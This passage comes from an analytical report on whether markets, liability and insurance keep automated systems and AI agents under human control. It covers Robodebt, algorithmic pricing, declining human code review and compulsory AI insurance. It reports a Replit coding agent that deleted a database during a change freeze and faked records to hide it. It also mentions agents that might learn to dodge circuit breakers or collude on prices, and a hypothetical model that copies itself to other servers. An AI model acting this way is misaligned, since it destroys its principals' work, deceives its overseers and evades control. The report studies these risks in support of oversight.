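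Competition law offers limited help. In the European Union, it forbids companies to agree on prices or coordinate them, but if two programs separately learn to avoid a price war, there may be no agreement for an investigator to find. Hadfield and Koh report one explanation for this behavior in simulations. A learning program that has tried too few low prices never discovers that undercutting its rival would be profitable, and forcing the programs to experiment more lowers prices. A regulator could in principle require more experimentation, but it would have to know how the software learns.

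Pricing software does not always weaken competition. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) tested several learning methods in simulated markets with two sellers. Prices stayed above the competitive level only when both sellers used a method called UCB, which gives extra weight to options it has tried less often. Every other combination led to prices close to the competitive level. The harm to customers may therefore depend on whether rival sellers happen to buy similar software, which no single seller controls.

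### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was a government programme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, and it had no competitors or shareholders. It came to public attention because it demanded money from people who did not owe it. According to Services Australia, the agency responsible, the scheme began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran under several names until late 2019.

The system compared the yearly income employers had reported to the tax office for a person with what that person had reported to the welfare agency. If the figures differed, the person had to explain the difference online. If it remained unexplained, the agency could spread the yearly income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and recalculate the benefit. One stage covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, according to passages of the official inquiry that Self-Employed Australia reprinted.

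This gives badly wrong results for anyone with irregular earnings. A hypothetical student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claims benefits. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the calculation produces an overpayment of A$425 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,525, even though she was entitled to everything she received.

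The agency had used averaging before, but Robodebt also changed who had to do the checking. A lawyer quoted by LSJ says that the agency had to be satisfied that someone was overpaid in a particular fortnight, which cannot be determined from a yearly figure. Instead, recipients had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips several years old. This resembles unverified deployment, except that the check was feasible and the agency had left it to the people it accused.

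*Accountability and justice*, a 2022 inquiry report, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The agency pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

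By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recounts. Tribunals repeatedly rejected the use of averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each ruling settled only one person's case, and the agency kept sending letters to everyone else. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer base debts on averaged income alone, and late that year the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging.

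Existing welfare law did not allow the government to base a debt on an average, so the court did not need a law about AI or automation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) nevertheless recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, including a clear route to review, publication of the rules and algorithms for outside experts to examine, and a body with power to audit such systems. It also recommended publishing first-instance welfare rulings of wider importance and creating a system for bringing them to senior officials' attention. These recommendations are not binding until ministers or parliament act on them.

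Robodebt complicates both sides of the argument about markets. No competitor forced the Australian government to automate, so a wish to save public money can be enough to make an organisation hand over decisions carelessly. But welfare recipients also lacked the protections that customers have, because they could not take their claims to another provider and no insurer was going to raise the agency's premium. Taxpayers paid the cost of the class action, whereas a firm's owners would have paid it in the private sector.

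### Who could stop the software, and who did

| Case | Who was harmed | When the harm became visible | Who could switch it off | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Investors who traded at distorted prices | Within minutes | The fund could stop its program, and the exchange could halt all E-mini trading | A five-second pause, followed by common rules for shares |
| Knight Capital | Mainly Knight | Within minutes | Knight | The firm's own losses, followed by an SEC penalty |
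| German petrol prices | Drivers | Years later, through statistical work | Each station or brand | Nothing in the study's evidence |
| Robodebt | At least 430,000 welfare recipients | By the end of 2016 | The agency and ministers | Court action, followed by a public inquiry |

In every case somebody could switch the software off, but they did so quickly only if it was losing them money. Knight was losing money and stopped its servers within 45 minutes, even though it had no plan for such an emergency. Australian ministers and officials did not receive the debt letters themselves, and they carried on for almost three years after heavy public criticism began. The petrol station owners were earning more with the software, so they had no reason to switch it off.

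The software in these cases never gained unchecked influence. Knight could trade without Power Peg, and Australia could pay benefits without averaging people's income. The cases are evidence about what makes people correct software while they still can.

Automated trading as a whole is a better example of dependence. After 2010, regulators added trading pauses and required brokers to control their orders, but they did not return the markets to human traders. In its order against Knight, the SEC described automated trading as increasingly important and expected companies' controls to keep pace with it. Earlier automation therefore offers examples of authorities limiting machines, but little evidence that a society can return a whole activity to people once it relies on machines to do it.

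### From fixed rules to AI agents

Investigators could explain these failures largely because fixed rules are easy to inspect. The fund's program followed volume, Power Peg had lost its counter, and Robodebt divided a year's income by 26. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) gave people a simplified version of the dashboards online sellers use to write pricing rules. Because these rules were also fixed, the researchers could list all 67,068 distinct strategies the dashboard allowed and calculate how any two would perform against each other. No such list exists for an AI agent that writes its own plan, and Hadfield and Koh warn that people cannot be sure what such an agent is trying to achieve.

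Hillenbrand and colleagues also let language models use the dashboard in place of people. Models that reason step by step before answering set substantially higher prices than the human sellers, mostly by choosing rules that matched a rival's price. Models without this ability undercut their rivals more often and set low prices. So the prices customers pay depend on what chooses the rules, even when the pricing software is equally simple. The German study, which covers software from 2017, may understate the effect that more capable agents could have on prices.

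For trading, the evidence on agents still comes from simulation and argument. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), in which learning programs traded a simulated asset. After random bad results, the programs learned that aggressive trading was unprofitable, so they all traded cautiously and earned more than competition would normally allow. The Brookings commentary *The HAL dilemma* (2025) argues that AI agents could also learn to avoid triggering circuit breakers, which the programs of 2010 could not do, but it does not test the idea. A halt at the exchange would still stop an agent's trades, but an agent might learn to do damage while staying just below the threshold that triggers a halt.

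An AI agent that could read payslips and telephone employers might have avoided Robodebt's averaging error altogether. But it might instead have produced a different, plausible explanation for each debt, and then no single court ruling would have shown that the whole scheme was unlawful.

A stock exchange can also stop for five seconds, or for the rest of the day, and reopen with its records intact. An electricity grid, however, has to match supply and demand continuously. If an AI agent is keeping overloaded lines from tripping, pausing the agent is safe only if an engineer or a simpler control system can take over at once. The grid company has to pay for that backup long before it is needed.

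## How companies use AI agents today

The number of companies using AI agents is weak evidence about how humans oversee them. Software development records are better evidence because they show who proposed each change to a program, who reviewed it and whether the company later undid it.

### How fast agents are spreading

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 percent of respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue said their organisations were scaling AI agents somewhere in the business, meaning they had moved beyond experiments and pilots. That share was up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations it stayed at 22 percent.

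Agents are still uncommon within any one business function. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12 percent of McKinsey's respondents were scaling them in IT, 10 percent in software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing.

Official US figures cover every kind of AI, not just agents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, estimates that 18 percent of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The share was higher when weighted by employment, at 32 percent, because large firms use AI more. By the second quarter of 2026, just over 21 percent of firms used it, according to TechInformed's account of research at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Older Census figures are not comparable. The Federal Reserve (2026) explains that the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 from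 AI use in "producing goods or services" to use in any business function, so a chart that spans that month can exaggerate the growth.

There is much less data on critical systems. Your AI Reference (2026), a website that summarised the Census results, reports that 33.9 percent of finance and insurance firms use AI, compared with 19.8 percent of all firms. McKinsey's figures on agents in health care come from only 52 respondents at insurers and hospitals, so if five of them had answered differently, the result would change by about 10 percentage points. The Census survey covers only businesses, so it leaves out courts, welfare offices and armies.

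Large organisations are expanding their use of agents even though few can point to higher profits. The share of McKinsey's respondents who credited AI with any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent, yet 60 percent expected their organisations to spend more on AI in the coming year. They may have good reasons, since 80 percent said AI had made them more productive, and owners of early electric factories also waited a long time for their returns. But so far, disappointing profits have not stopped the largest companies from handing work over to AI.

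About one in five respondents said that running costs had limited their use of AI. These limits have little to do with safety, though, and a company that uses fewer agents to save money might also check them less.

AI has also led fewer companies to cut jobs than managers expected. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents thought AI would shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14 percent reported in 2026 that it had. Even so, 39 percent now expect cuts over the next year. Kulveit and colleagues warned that such expectations can discourage worker training even when they prove wrong.

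### A company that doubled its output of code

Hospitals and energy companies increasingly write their own software with AI. In McKinsey's survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. Health care and energy were among the sectors where this was most common, so how carefully people review AI-written code matters well beyond the software industry.

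*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a customer-support software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging it makes it part of the product.

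He and colleagues studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI may not explain all of this increase. He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated that developers produced 1.46 times as much with AI. This estimate is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

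By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them had grown by a factor of only 1.5. Each person therefore had about twice as many to review, and the company turned to automated reviewers.

| Share of all pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
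| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell, but the number they reviewed more than doubled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. People reviewed about 89 of the 100 in early 2025 and about 211 of the 310 in April 2026, so the number left unreviewed grew about ninefold, from about 11 to 99.

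A pull request written by AI was as likely to get a human review as the same developer's other pull requests that month. It also drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging. Human review declined for all code because people could not keep up with the volume. Late in the study, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

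### What steady merge and revert rates can show

The company's main quality measures barely changed. The merge rate fell slightly, and so did the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change.

The merge rate is a poor measure of review because reviewers help decide what the company merges. If they approved everything without reading it, the merge rate would be 100 percent.

Reverts are better evidence, because developers would have had to undo a larger share of changes if weaker review had let through many that quickly broke the product. He and colleagues also found that in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same code repository than to open a new feature. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop.

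But developers revert a change only after someone has noticed the problem. The revert rate therefore doesn't count security holes that no attacker has found, or code that works today but that nobody understands well enough to repair. A grid company's program for restarting the network after a blackout could contain a fault for ten years before anyone needed to use the software. Catalini and colleagues' model predicts that people will leave such work unchecked because the true result takes so long to appear.

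The revert rate may also have held steady because many of the old reviews caught few faults, or because the AI reviewers catch most of what people used to catch. In that case, the company sensibly stopped paying for checks it did not need. But engineers also learn how a program works by reviewing one another's code. A company that gives up human review may lose this knowledge even if faults don't increase, and it would need that knowledge to take the work back from AI.

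He et al. regard their productivity estimates as an upper bound for the industry, since the company they studied put no limits on AI spending and had many new programs. Its products also do not run hospitals or power grids, whose owners might be slower to automate review.

Public software projects show a similar but uneven decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a small number of very productive contributors may account for it. Among contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below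 30 percent, though it fell to 40 percent in repositories that were active throughout.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by a person with an AI tool closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got their AI-assisted work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four out of five coding agents received more comments than those written by people. Agents do not always lead to less review, and the decline looks clearest where one person runs a lot of automated work.

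### Staying good at supervision

The software company could bring back human review fairly easily while it still employed people who could do it well. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that employees may lose this ability even if companies keep them all on the payroll, because "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on other researchers' studies of automation and AI, and reports no new experiment.

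Mitchell and colleagues start from what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more work, its operators get less practice, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to step in. Applied to agents, the argument has several steps:

- An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can read them, and keeps asking for approval. After many harmless requests, the person begins to approve without paying attention.
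- With less practice, the person also becomes worse at judging the agent's work.
- Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent learns to write plans that are easy to skim, whether or not they are sound.

The evidence gets weaker with each step. Developers who use coding agents report tedium and loss of attention, and some take shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct because it passes automated tests. Studies of AI users have found declining skills and less critical thinking, but some of these studies involve quite different work, such as writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened to any deployed agent.

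The records of He and colleagues cannot show whether supervision weakened people's skills. Approvals without comment roughly doubled for the typical reviewer, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. Fatigue or a shortage of time could explain this. Researchers would have to test the same reviewers repeatedly to find out whether their skills had declined.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, while an agent acts, and the user must follow and authorise its plan as it unfolds. This makes supervision harder, but doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept a second objection, that better tools would solve the problem. Clearer explanations and logs would help, but people often don't read them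 closely, and a convincing explanation can make them trust a wrong answer.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that companies make staff practise regularly without AI, move them between tasks, and have them record their own judgement before they see the agent's. They also recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving the work, and that companies remove productivity targets that discourage careful checking. The company in He and colleagues' study had set such a target.

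A company could also plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many its staff catch. If a grid company slipped 20 faulty switching plans into the agent's work every month, and its engineers caught 18 in January but 11 in June, managers would know that oversight was weakening before an accident happened. The test is cheap, and a company worried about its own losses has good reason to run it.

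Most of the other measures take up working hours, so a company under pressure to cut costs may drop them. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI, so a software maker that added these safeguards could lose sales to one that didn't.

### Do bad results make companies stop?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders said they had "intentionally slowed implementation" because they worried about errors and malfunctions. It also cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so benefits if businesses see those risks as serious but manageable.

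The two figures fit together if many leaders hesitate because they know they are not ready. But a leader who delayed a project by a week for extra testing could give the same answer as one who delayed it by two years. This kind of caution is not new. ASIS International's *Companies Adopting Artificial Intelligence Are Concerned About the Risks* describes a 2020 Deloitte survey in which more than half of over 2,000 executives said that emerging risks had slowed their adoption of AI. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents now report regular use of AI in at least one business function. Caution can therefore slow companies down without stopping them from handing over a great deal of work within a few years.

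The software vendor GoTo and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed IT leaders and employees. Tech.co's *A Quarter of IT Leaders Say AI Mistakes Have Impacted Their Business* reports that a large majority of them did not want their companies to slow investment in AI. They held this view despite reports of actual losses, which might be a stronger deterrent than worry. According to 961 Today, 25 percent of the IT leaders said that AI errors had affected customers or operations, and 23 percent reported direct financial losses or other effects on their organisations.

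That is not necessarily careless, because AI may save a company more than its errors cost. But the survey does not show how large the losses were, and GoTo sells technology to the kind of people it surveyed.

PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption* reports a June 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of AI agent projects by the end of 2027. Gartner expected the reasons to be rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. If the forecast proves right, markets will have stopped many poor projects. That would not resolve the harder case, in which an agent saves its owner money while people gradually lose the ability to correct it.

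If a company gave work back to people after relying on an agent, that would be stronger evidence of restraint, especially if the agent was still profitable, because the company would have to recruit and retrain staff and accept higher costs. McKinsey's survey records how many organisations are expanding their use of agents, but not how many have withdrawn an agent, or why.

The McKinsey survey does give some support to the view that careful companies do better. About 6 percent of respondents credited AI with at least 5 percent of their organisation's operating profit and described its value as significant. They were more likely than others to say that their organisations had decided when a person must check AI output and that they were working to reduce unauthorised or unintended actions by AI. Their organisations were also more than three times as likely to be scaling agents in most business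 functions. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that companies will find good control profitable.

However, this group has only 92 people, who judged both their organisations' controls and the profits from AI. Better-managed companies may simply have more of both.

### Incidents compared with use

If AI systems were becoming more reliable, companies might have good reason to check them less. Trout and colleagues tried to measure whether reported incidents were growing more slowly than use. They built one index of incidents and one of use, set both to 1 in 2023, and divided the first by the second:

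incident-to-usage ratio = incident index / usage index.

The incident index averages the growth of four series: incidents in a public database, lawsuits involving the newest kinds of AI, OpenAI's reports on matters such as harmful content and banned accounts, and Anthropic's reports on similar matters. The usage index combines the number of users, the number of messages, the amount of text AI models process, and business spending on access to the models, with spending counted double.

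By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. The ratio of incidents to usage was therefore about 0.20, a fall of about 80 percent in two years. The result does not depend on any one series, since the fall ranged from 69 to 89 percent when Trout and colleagues left out each in turn.

Trout and colleagues are frank about the index's weaknesses, which do not all distort it in the same direction:

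- The public database depends largely on news coverage. As AI becomes ordinary, journalists may report fewer of its failures, which would make it look safer than it is.
- The reports from OpenAI and Anthropic include harm they prevented, such as by banning an account. This makes incidents look more common. Better detection also raises the count, even if nothing worse is happening.
- Newer models often process much more text to answer the same question. If one task takes five times as much text as before, that part of the usage index rises fivefold although people have done no more work.
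- Most of the usage figures come from consumers chatting with AI, so they reveal little about agents inside companies.

A comparison within one company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's consolidated count of moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by only 12.5 percent. The comparison covers a single year, and better detection may hide some of the improvement.

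Use has grown so quickly that even a large fall in the ratio would leave more incidents in total. The index also doesn't measure how serious incidents are. An invented refund policy counts as one incident. So would the case in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a working database after being told to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from false refund promises in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. For a power grid, one rare, very large failure could matter more than a thousand small ones.

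Nobody knows how often agents fail inside companies, because companies have reason to keep failures quiet. A grid company choosing between two agents therefore cannot reliably look up how often either has failed at other utilities.

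## Liability and insurance

The strongest market-based answer combines liability with insurance. Courts make firms pay for harm to outsiders, and insurers turn the distant threat of lawsuits into an annual premium. Insurance helps because an insurer that covered several hundred utilities would lose money whenever an agent it covered did damage. It would also have some of the failure records that a single grid company lacks, because its customers must report a loss before they can claim for it.

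### When the threat of a lawsuit is too small

Suppose a firm sells an AI agent that runs electricity grids, and each year the agent has a 1 percent chance of causing a blackout that does $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. A better testing programme would cut the chance to 0.1 percent and the expected harm by $900 million a year. If courts make the firm pay for all the damage, and it can afford to, it will buy the programme at any price below $900 million a year. Economists say a firm takes efficient care when it adds precautions until the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents.

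Now suppose the firm's assets are worth only $10 billion. It can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $100 million a year, and the testing programme saves it just $90 million. If the programme costs $250 million, this judgment-proof firm won't run it.

The firm has no reason to buy insurance either. If an insurer offered $20 billion of cover for $200 million a year, the premium would equal the expected payout. After the blackout, the insurer would pay the victims $20 billion, but they would still have claims worth $80 billion, and the firm would still go bankrupt. Its owners would have paid the premiums and saved nothing. This is the standard argument for making insurance compulsory.

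Once the firm has to buy the cover, the testing programme cuts its premium from $200 million to $20 million, provided the insurer can see the programme and sets its price accordingly. The firm saves that $180 million plus $90 million in expected losses of its own, so it now buys the programme.

| Situation | Money at stake for the firm and its insurer | Most the firm would pay each year for the testing |
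|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $10 billion | $90 million |
| $2 billion of compulsory cover | $12 billion | $108 million |
| $20 billion of compulsory cover | $30 billion | $270 million |
| Firm can pay for all the damage | $100 billion | $900 million |

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. At that limit, the firm in this example still has less than a third of the incentive that full liability would give it.

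Real firms may behave better or worse than the example suggests. Bankruptcy also costs owners their future profits, which gives them another reason to be careful. But Trout describes work by Evans and Gilpatric (2017) showing that a firm may take even less care than its limited assets would predict if poor sales are the greater threat to its survival. For example, a start-up that will run out of money in 18 months has more to fear from a slow launch than from a 1 percent chance of a blackout.

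Studies of environmental damage support the basic theory. According to Trout, they provide strong evidence that firms that couldn't pay for an accident take less care, and that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

### What an insurer can do

An insurer has several ways to influence a grid company. It can charge less if the company's AI agent cannot open switches without approval. It can make a tested manual backup a condition of the policy, send engineers to audit the control room, and refuse to pay if the company broke the conditions. It can also refuse to cover the company. Refusal is a serious threat wherever customers insist on insurance, and Trout says AI developers can hardly do business with large companies without general liability and cyber policies.

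Drivers and property owners have responded to this kind of pressure. In one American study that Trout cites, safer drivers were more likely to let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount, and they became 30 percent safer once monitored. Car insurers also fund a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes owners of commercial buildings who fitted new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates after premiums rose.

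Insurance also creates moral hazard, and another study cited by Trout found strong evidence of it among insured drivers. Insurance therefore reduces risk only when the insurer's efforts to prevent harm outweigh the carelessness its policies cause.

Trout's framework compares how much care firms would take without insurance with the efficient level of care. He calls anything that causes a gap between them a "background distortion". Firms may be judgment-proof, managers may leave before a rare accident happens, founders may be overconfident, and companies may expect the government to rescue them. Insurance widens the gap through moral hazard and narrows it through the insurer's inspections, conditions and research, so it reduces harm overall only if the narrowing is larger. If firms would already take efficient care without insurance, it can't usefully make them more careful.

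Trout says that the AI insurer he works for, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, did not fund this research.

### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

The size of the gap depends partly on who gets hurt. Trout sorts accidents by victim and by scale, with examples like these:

| | Customers harmed | Outsiders harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows an AI model's bad advice | A model reproduces a stranger's copyrighted work |
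| Rare, with damage above $100 million | An AI coding agent introduces a fault that shuts down a client's platform | A model under test copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

Customers already punish firms for many of the accidents that hurt customers, so Trout thinks insurers can add little there. He expects insurance to help most with rare, very large accidents that hurt outsiders, since those victims aren't customers and can't respond by buying less, and managers find such accidents easy to ignore.

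Research on pollution fits this pattern. Insurance against small, frequent pollution appears to increase it in some cases, and at best reduces it slightly. Insurance against rare disasters, such as oil spills and leaks from waste storage tanks, appears to reduce harm. One reason is that insurers give far more attention to a single large policy than to thousands of small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

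A blackout harms both the grid company, as the AI supplier's customer, and households, as third parties. The grid company can sue the supplier or switch to another, but this protects households only to the extent of the company's own losses.

### The case for a narrow, compulsory scheme

Trout applied his framework to the companies that build the most advanced AI models and concluded that judgment-proofness was not their main problem. This surprised him, because he and other researchers had previously argued that it was. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a $20 billion damages bill would not have bankrupted them. It could plausibly have bankrupted several start-ups, perhaps including OpenAI, which investors then valued at $300 billion.

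Trout tested whether AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages, choosing that figure because it is roughly what insurers could pay. A disaster could cost far more, and any company becomes judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what it owes, if the damage is large enough. Small firms that build agents on another company's model also have much less money than the developers Trout examined.

Trout thinks other distortions matter more for the leading developers. They are racing for market share, and research on rare disasters gives them little advantage, especially since competitors can copy much of it. One developer's disaster could also frighten customers away from all of them, so the careless developer would bear only part of the loss.

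Accurate premiums would not solve these problems on their own. A developer whose premium equals its expected damages faces the same choice between safety research and faster growth as one that pays the damages directly. Trout expects the improvement to come from insurers' own actions, such as setting minimum safety rules and funding research. An insurer that covers every leading developer has no stake in which one wins, and it benefits from safety research whichever of them uses it.

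He therefore contrasts two ways to make insurance compulsory:

| | Weak design | Trout's preferred design |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Many developers and companies that use AI | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| What it covers | Many harms, most of them small | Specific catastrophes, including the failure of critical infrastructure |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
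| Exclusions | Insurers may leave out catastrophes | Insurers must cover the named catastrophes |
| Insuring through one's own subsidiary | Allowed | Banned |

The ban on subsidiaries matters because the largest technology companies already own insurers that cover only their parent company, and such an insurer would have the same incentive as its parent to win the AI race.

Ordinary insurers would probably not offer the cover Trout wants. From conversations with insurers, he thinks a few might sell policies of several hundred million dollars for 6 to 10 percent of the sum insured each year, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for a typical cyber policy. He expects no insurer to offer much more than $500 million. He would prefer a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers. The developers would share any surplus, so they would all gain from preventing accidents and have a reason to watch one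 another. If they failed to set one up, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly.

In the example of the judgment-proof firm, adding $2 billion of cover raises the amount the firm would spend on testing from $90 million to only $108 million. The policy's price could therefore give the firm little extra reason to test. The scheme would have to rely on the mutual's inspections, safety rules and research, and the developers who own the mutual would elect its board.

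The scheme also applies to AI developers, but a grid company decides whether to keep engineers who can run its network by hand. Trout leaves open whether developers or the companies using AI could reduce the harm more cheaply. A developer's insurer could demand limits on how customers use an agent, but it would know much less about their control rooms than about the model.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for Trout's proposal. When the American nuclear industry began, insurers would not cover the power stations. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which made insurance compulsory and backed it with government money. A specialist insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, came to provide the cover. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects the stations and sets premiums according to what it finds.

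In 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, even though the operator had this insurance. Nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without it. After Three Mile Island, the owners of nuclear stations realised that an accident at one company could ruin them all. They set up an institute to inspect stations and a mutual insurer that accepts only the institute's members. The inspections now affect what each company pays for insurance. Trout calls the result an unusually effective case of an industry regulating itself.

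The owners formed a mutual only after an accident. Congress had required all of them in 1975 to share the cost of any very large accident, but they would pay only after one happened, and the requirement didn't lead them to form a mutual. Throughout this period, a public regulator could also take away a company's licence. The nuclear precedent therefore supports compulsory insurance alongside regulation, but is little evidence of what insurance could do alone.

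Sharing a reputation can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, the case began to reveal embarrassing facts about both companies. Other nuclear plant owners pressured both companies, and they abruptly settled out of court. AI developers who jointly own a mutual insurer might also be tempted to keep embarrassing facts secret after a serious accident.

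### Cyber insurance and the lawyers

Tomei and colleagues find the example of cyber insurance encouraging. They argue that insurers charge lower premiums to companies with good security and refuse to cover those with poor security, so companies can see what weak defences cost them.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 paper Trout cites, reach a much less favourable conclusion. A liability insurer can save money by preventing harm, but also by making harm harder to prove. Schwarcz and Wolff find that cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hide damaging information, which reduces companies' liability but increases the risk of harm.

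Keeping accident reports confidential to limit liability could be a serious problem with AI agents. Suppose an agent at one utility opens the wrong switch because of a fault that also exists at fifty others. An engineer's report would help the other utilities prevent the same accident, but it would also help the victims of the first one sue. If a lawyer keeps the report confidential, the insurer may pay less in damages while the other fifty utilities remain at risk.

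Trout accepts that insurers sometimes behave this way, and he recommends strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was not careless. Legal manoeuvres would then save less money, so preventing accidents would become the better investment. But a victim would still have to show that the agent caused the harm, and the confidential report may be the best evidence of that. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers encourage or require a structured report on the causes of an incident before they settle a major claim. These reports would help other utilities only if insurers shared what they learned, and Trout and colleagues also recommend a common database of incidents.

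Insurers in a new market may also carelessly underprice policies to attract customers and collect data on losses. An insurer can survive this if claims are small, but one catastrophe could bankrupt it before it has collected useful data.

### Terrorism, pandemics and the risks nobody imagined

The attacks of 11 September 2001 caused ruinous losses for insurers, who had not seriously considered an attack on that scale, and affordable terrorism cover then disappeared. Trout and colleagues say this froze construction and grounded aviation. The US government responded by promising to bear part of the cost of future attacks, which brought private insurers back. But the government charges insurers essentially flat rates for this support, and only after an attack. Trout cites evidence that the American programme has made insurers less careful than similar programmes in other rich countries have.

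Life insurers had priced the risk of many deaths from a pandemic fairly well, but business-interruption insurers had not expected governments to close so much of the economy in 2020. Trout concludes that insurers do reasonably well with dangers they have identified, even if the odds are very uncertain, but badly with those nobody has imagined. He adds that markets and governments did not foresee the attacks or the lockdowns either.

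People have been describing AI-caused blackouts and cyberattacks for years, and this publicity may lead insurers to encourage prevention. In the 1990s, similar publicity about the "millennium bug" led insurers to push their customers to fix their computers. But insurers also excluded the losses from their policies, which protected the insurers whether or not customers fixed anything.

### The market in 2026

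Most insurance for AI agents is unintentional. Trout and colleagues report that most of the risk is covered by ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies that do not mention AI, which the industry calls silent coverage. Insurers have not charged for the risk, so a company with a reckless agent may pay the same premium as one with a careful agent or no agent. Silent coverage therefore creates moral hazard, while insurers provide almost none of the supervision that could offset it.

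Insurers may also overestimate how well their customers manage AI risk. In a survey of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, nearly half thought their policyholders managed it adequately. In Deloitte's survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature model for governing agents. The surveys covered different people and different questions, so they do not prove the underwriters wrong, but the difference is large enough to worry about.

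Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies, so companies no longer get cover for AI risks without paying for it. The exclusions could make a company more cautious about deploying an agent, but they could also leave victims with nobody able to pay them. Until insurers write clearer policies, much depends on the courts, which tend to interpret ambiguous terms in the customer's favour.

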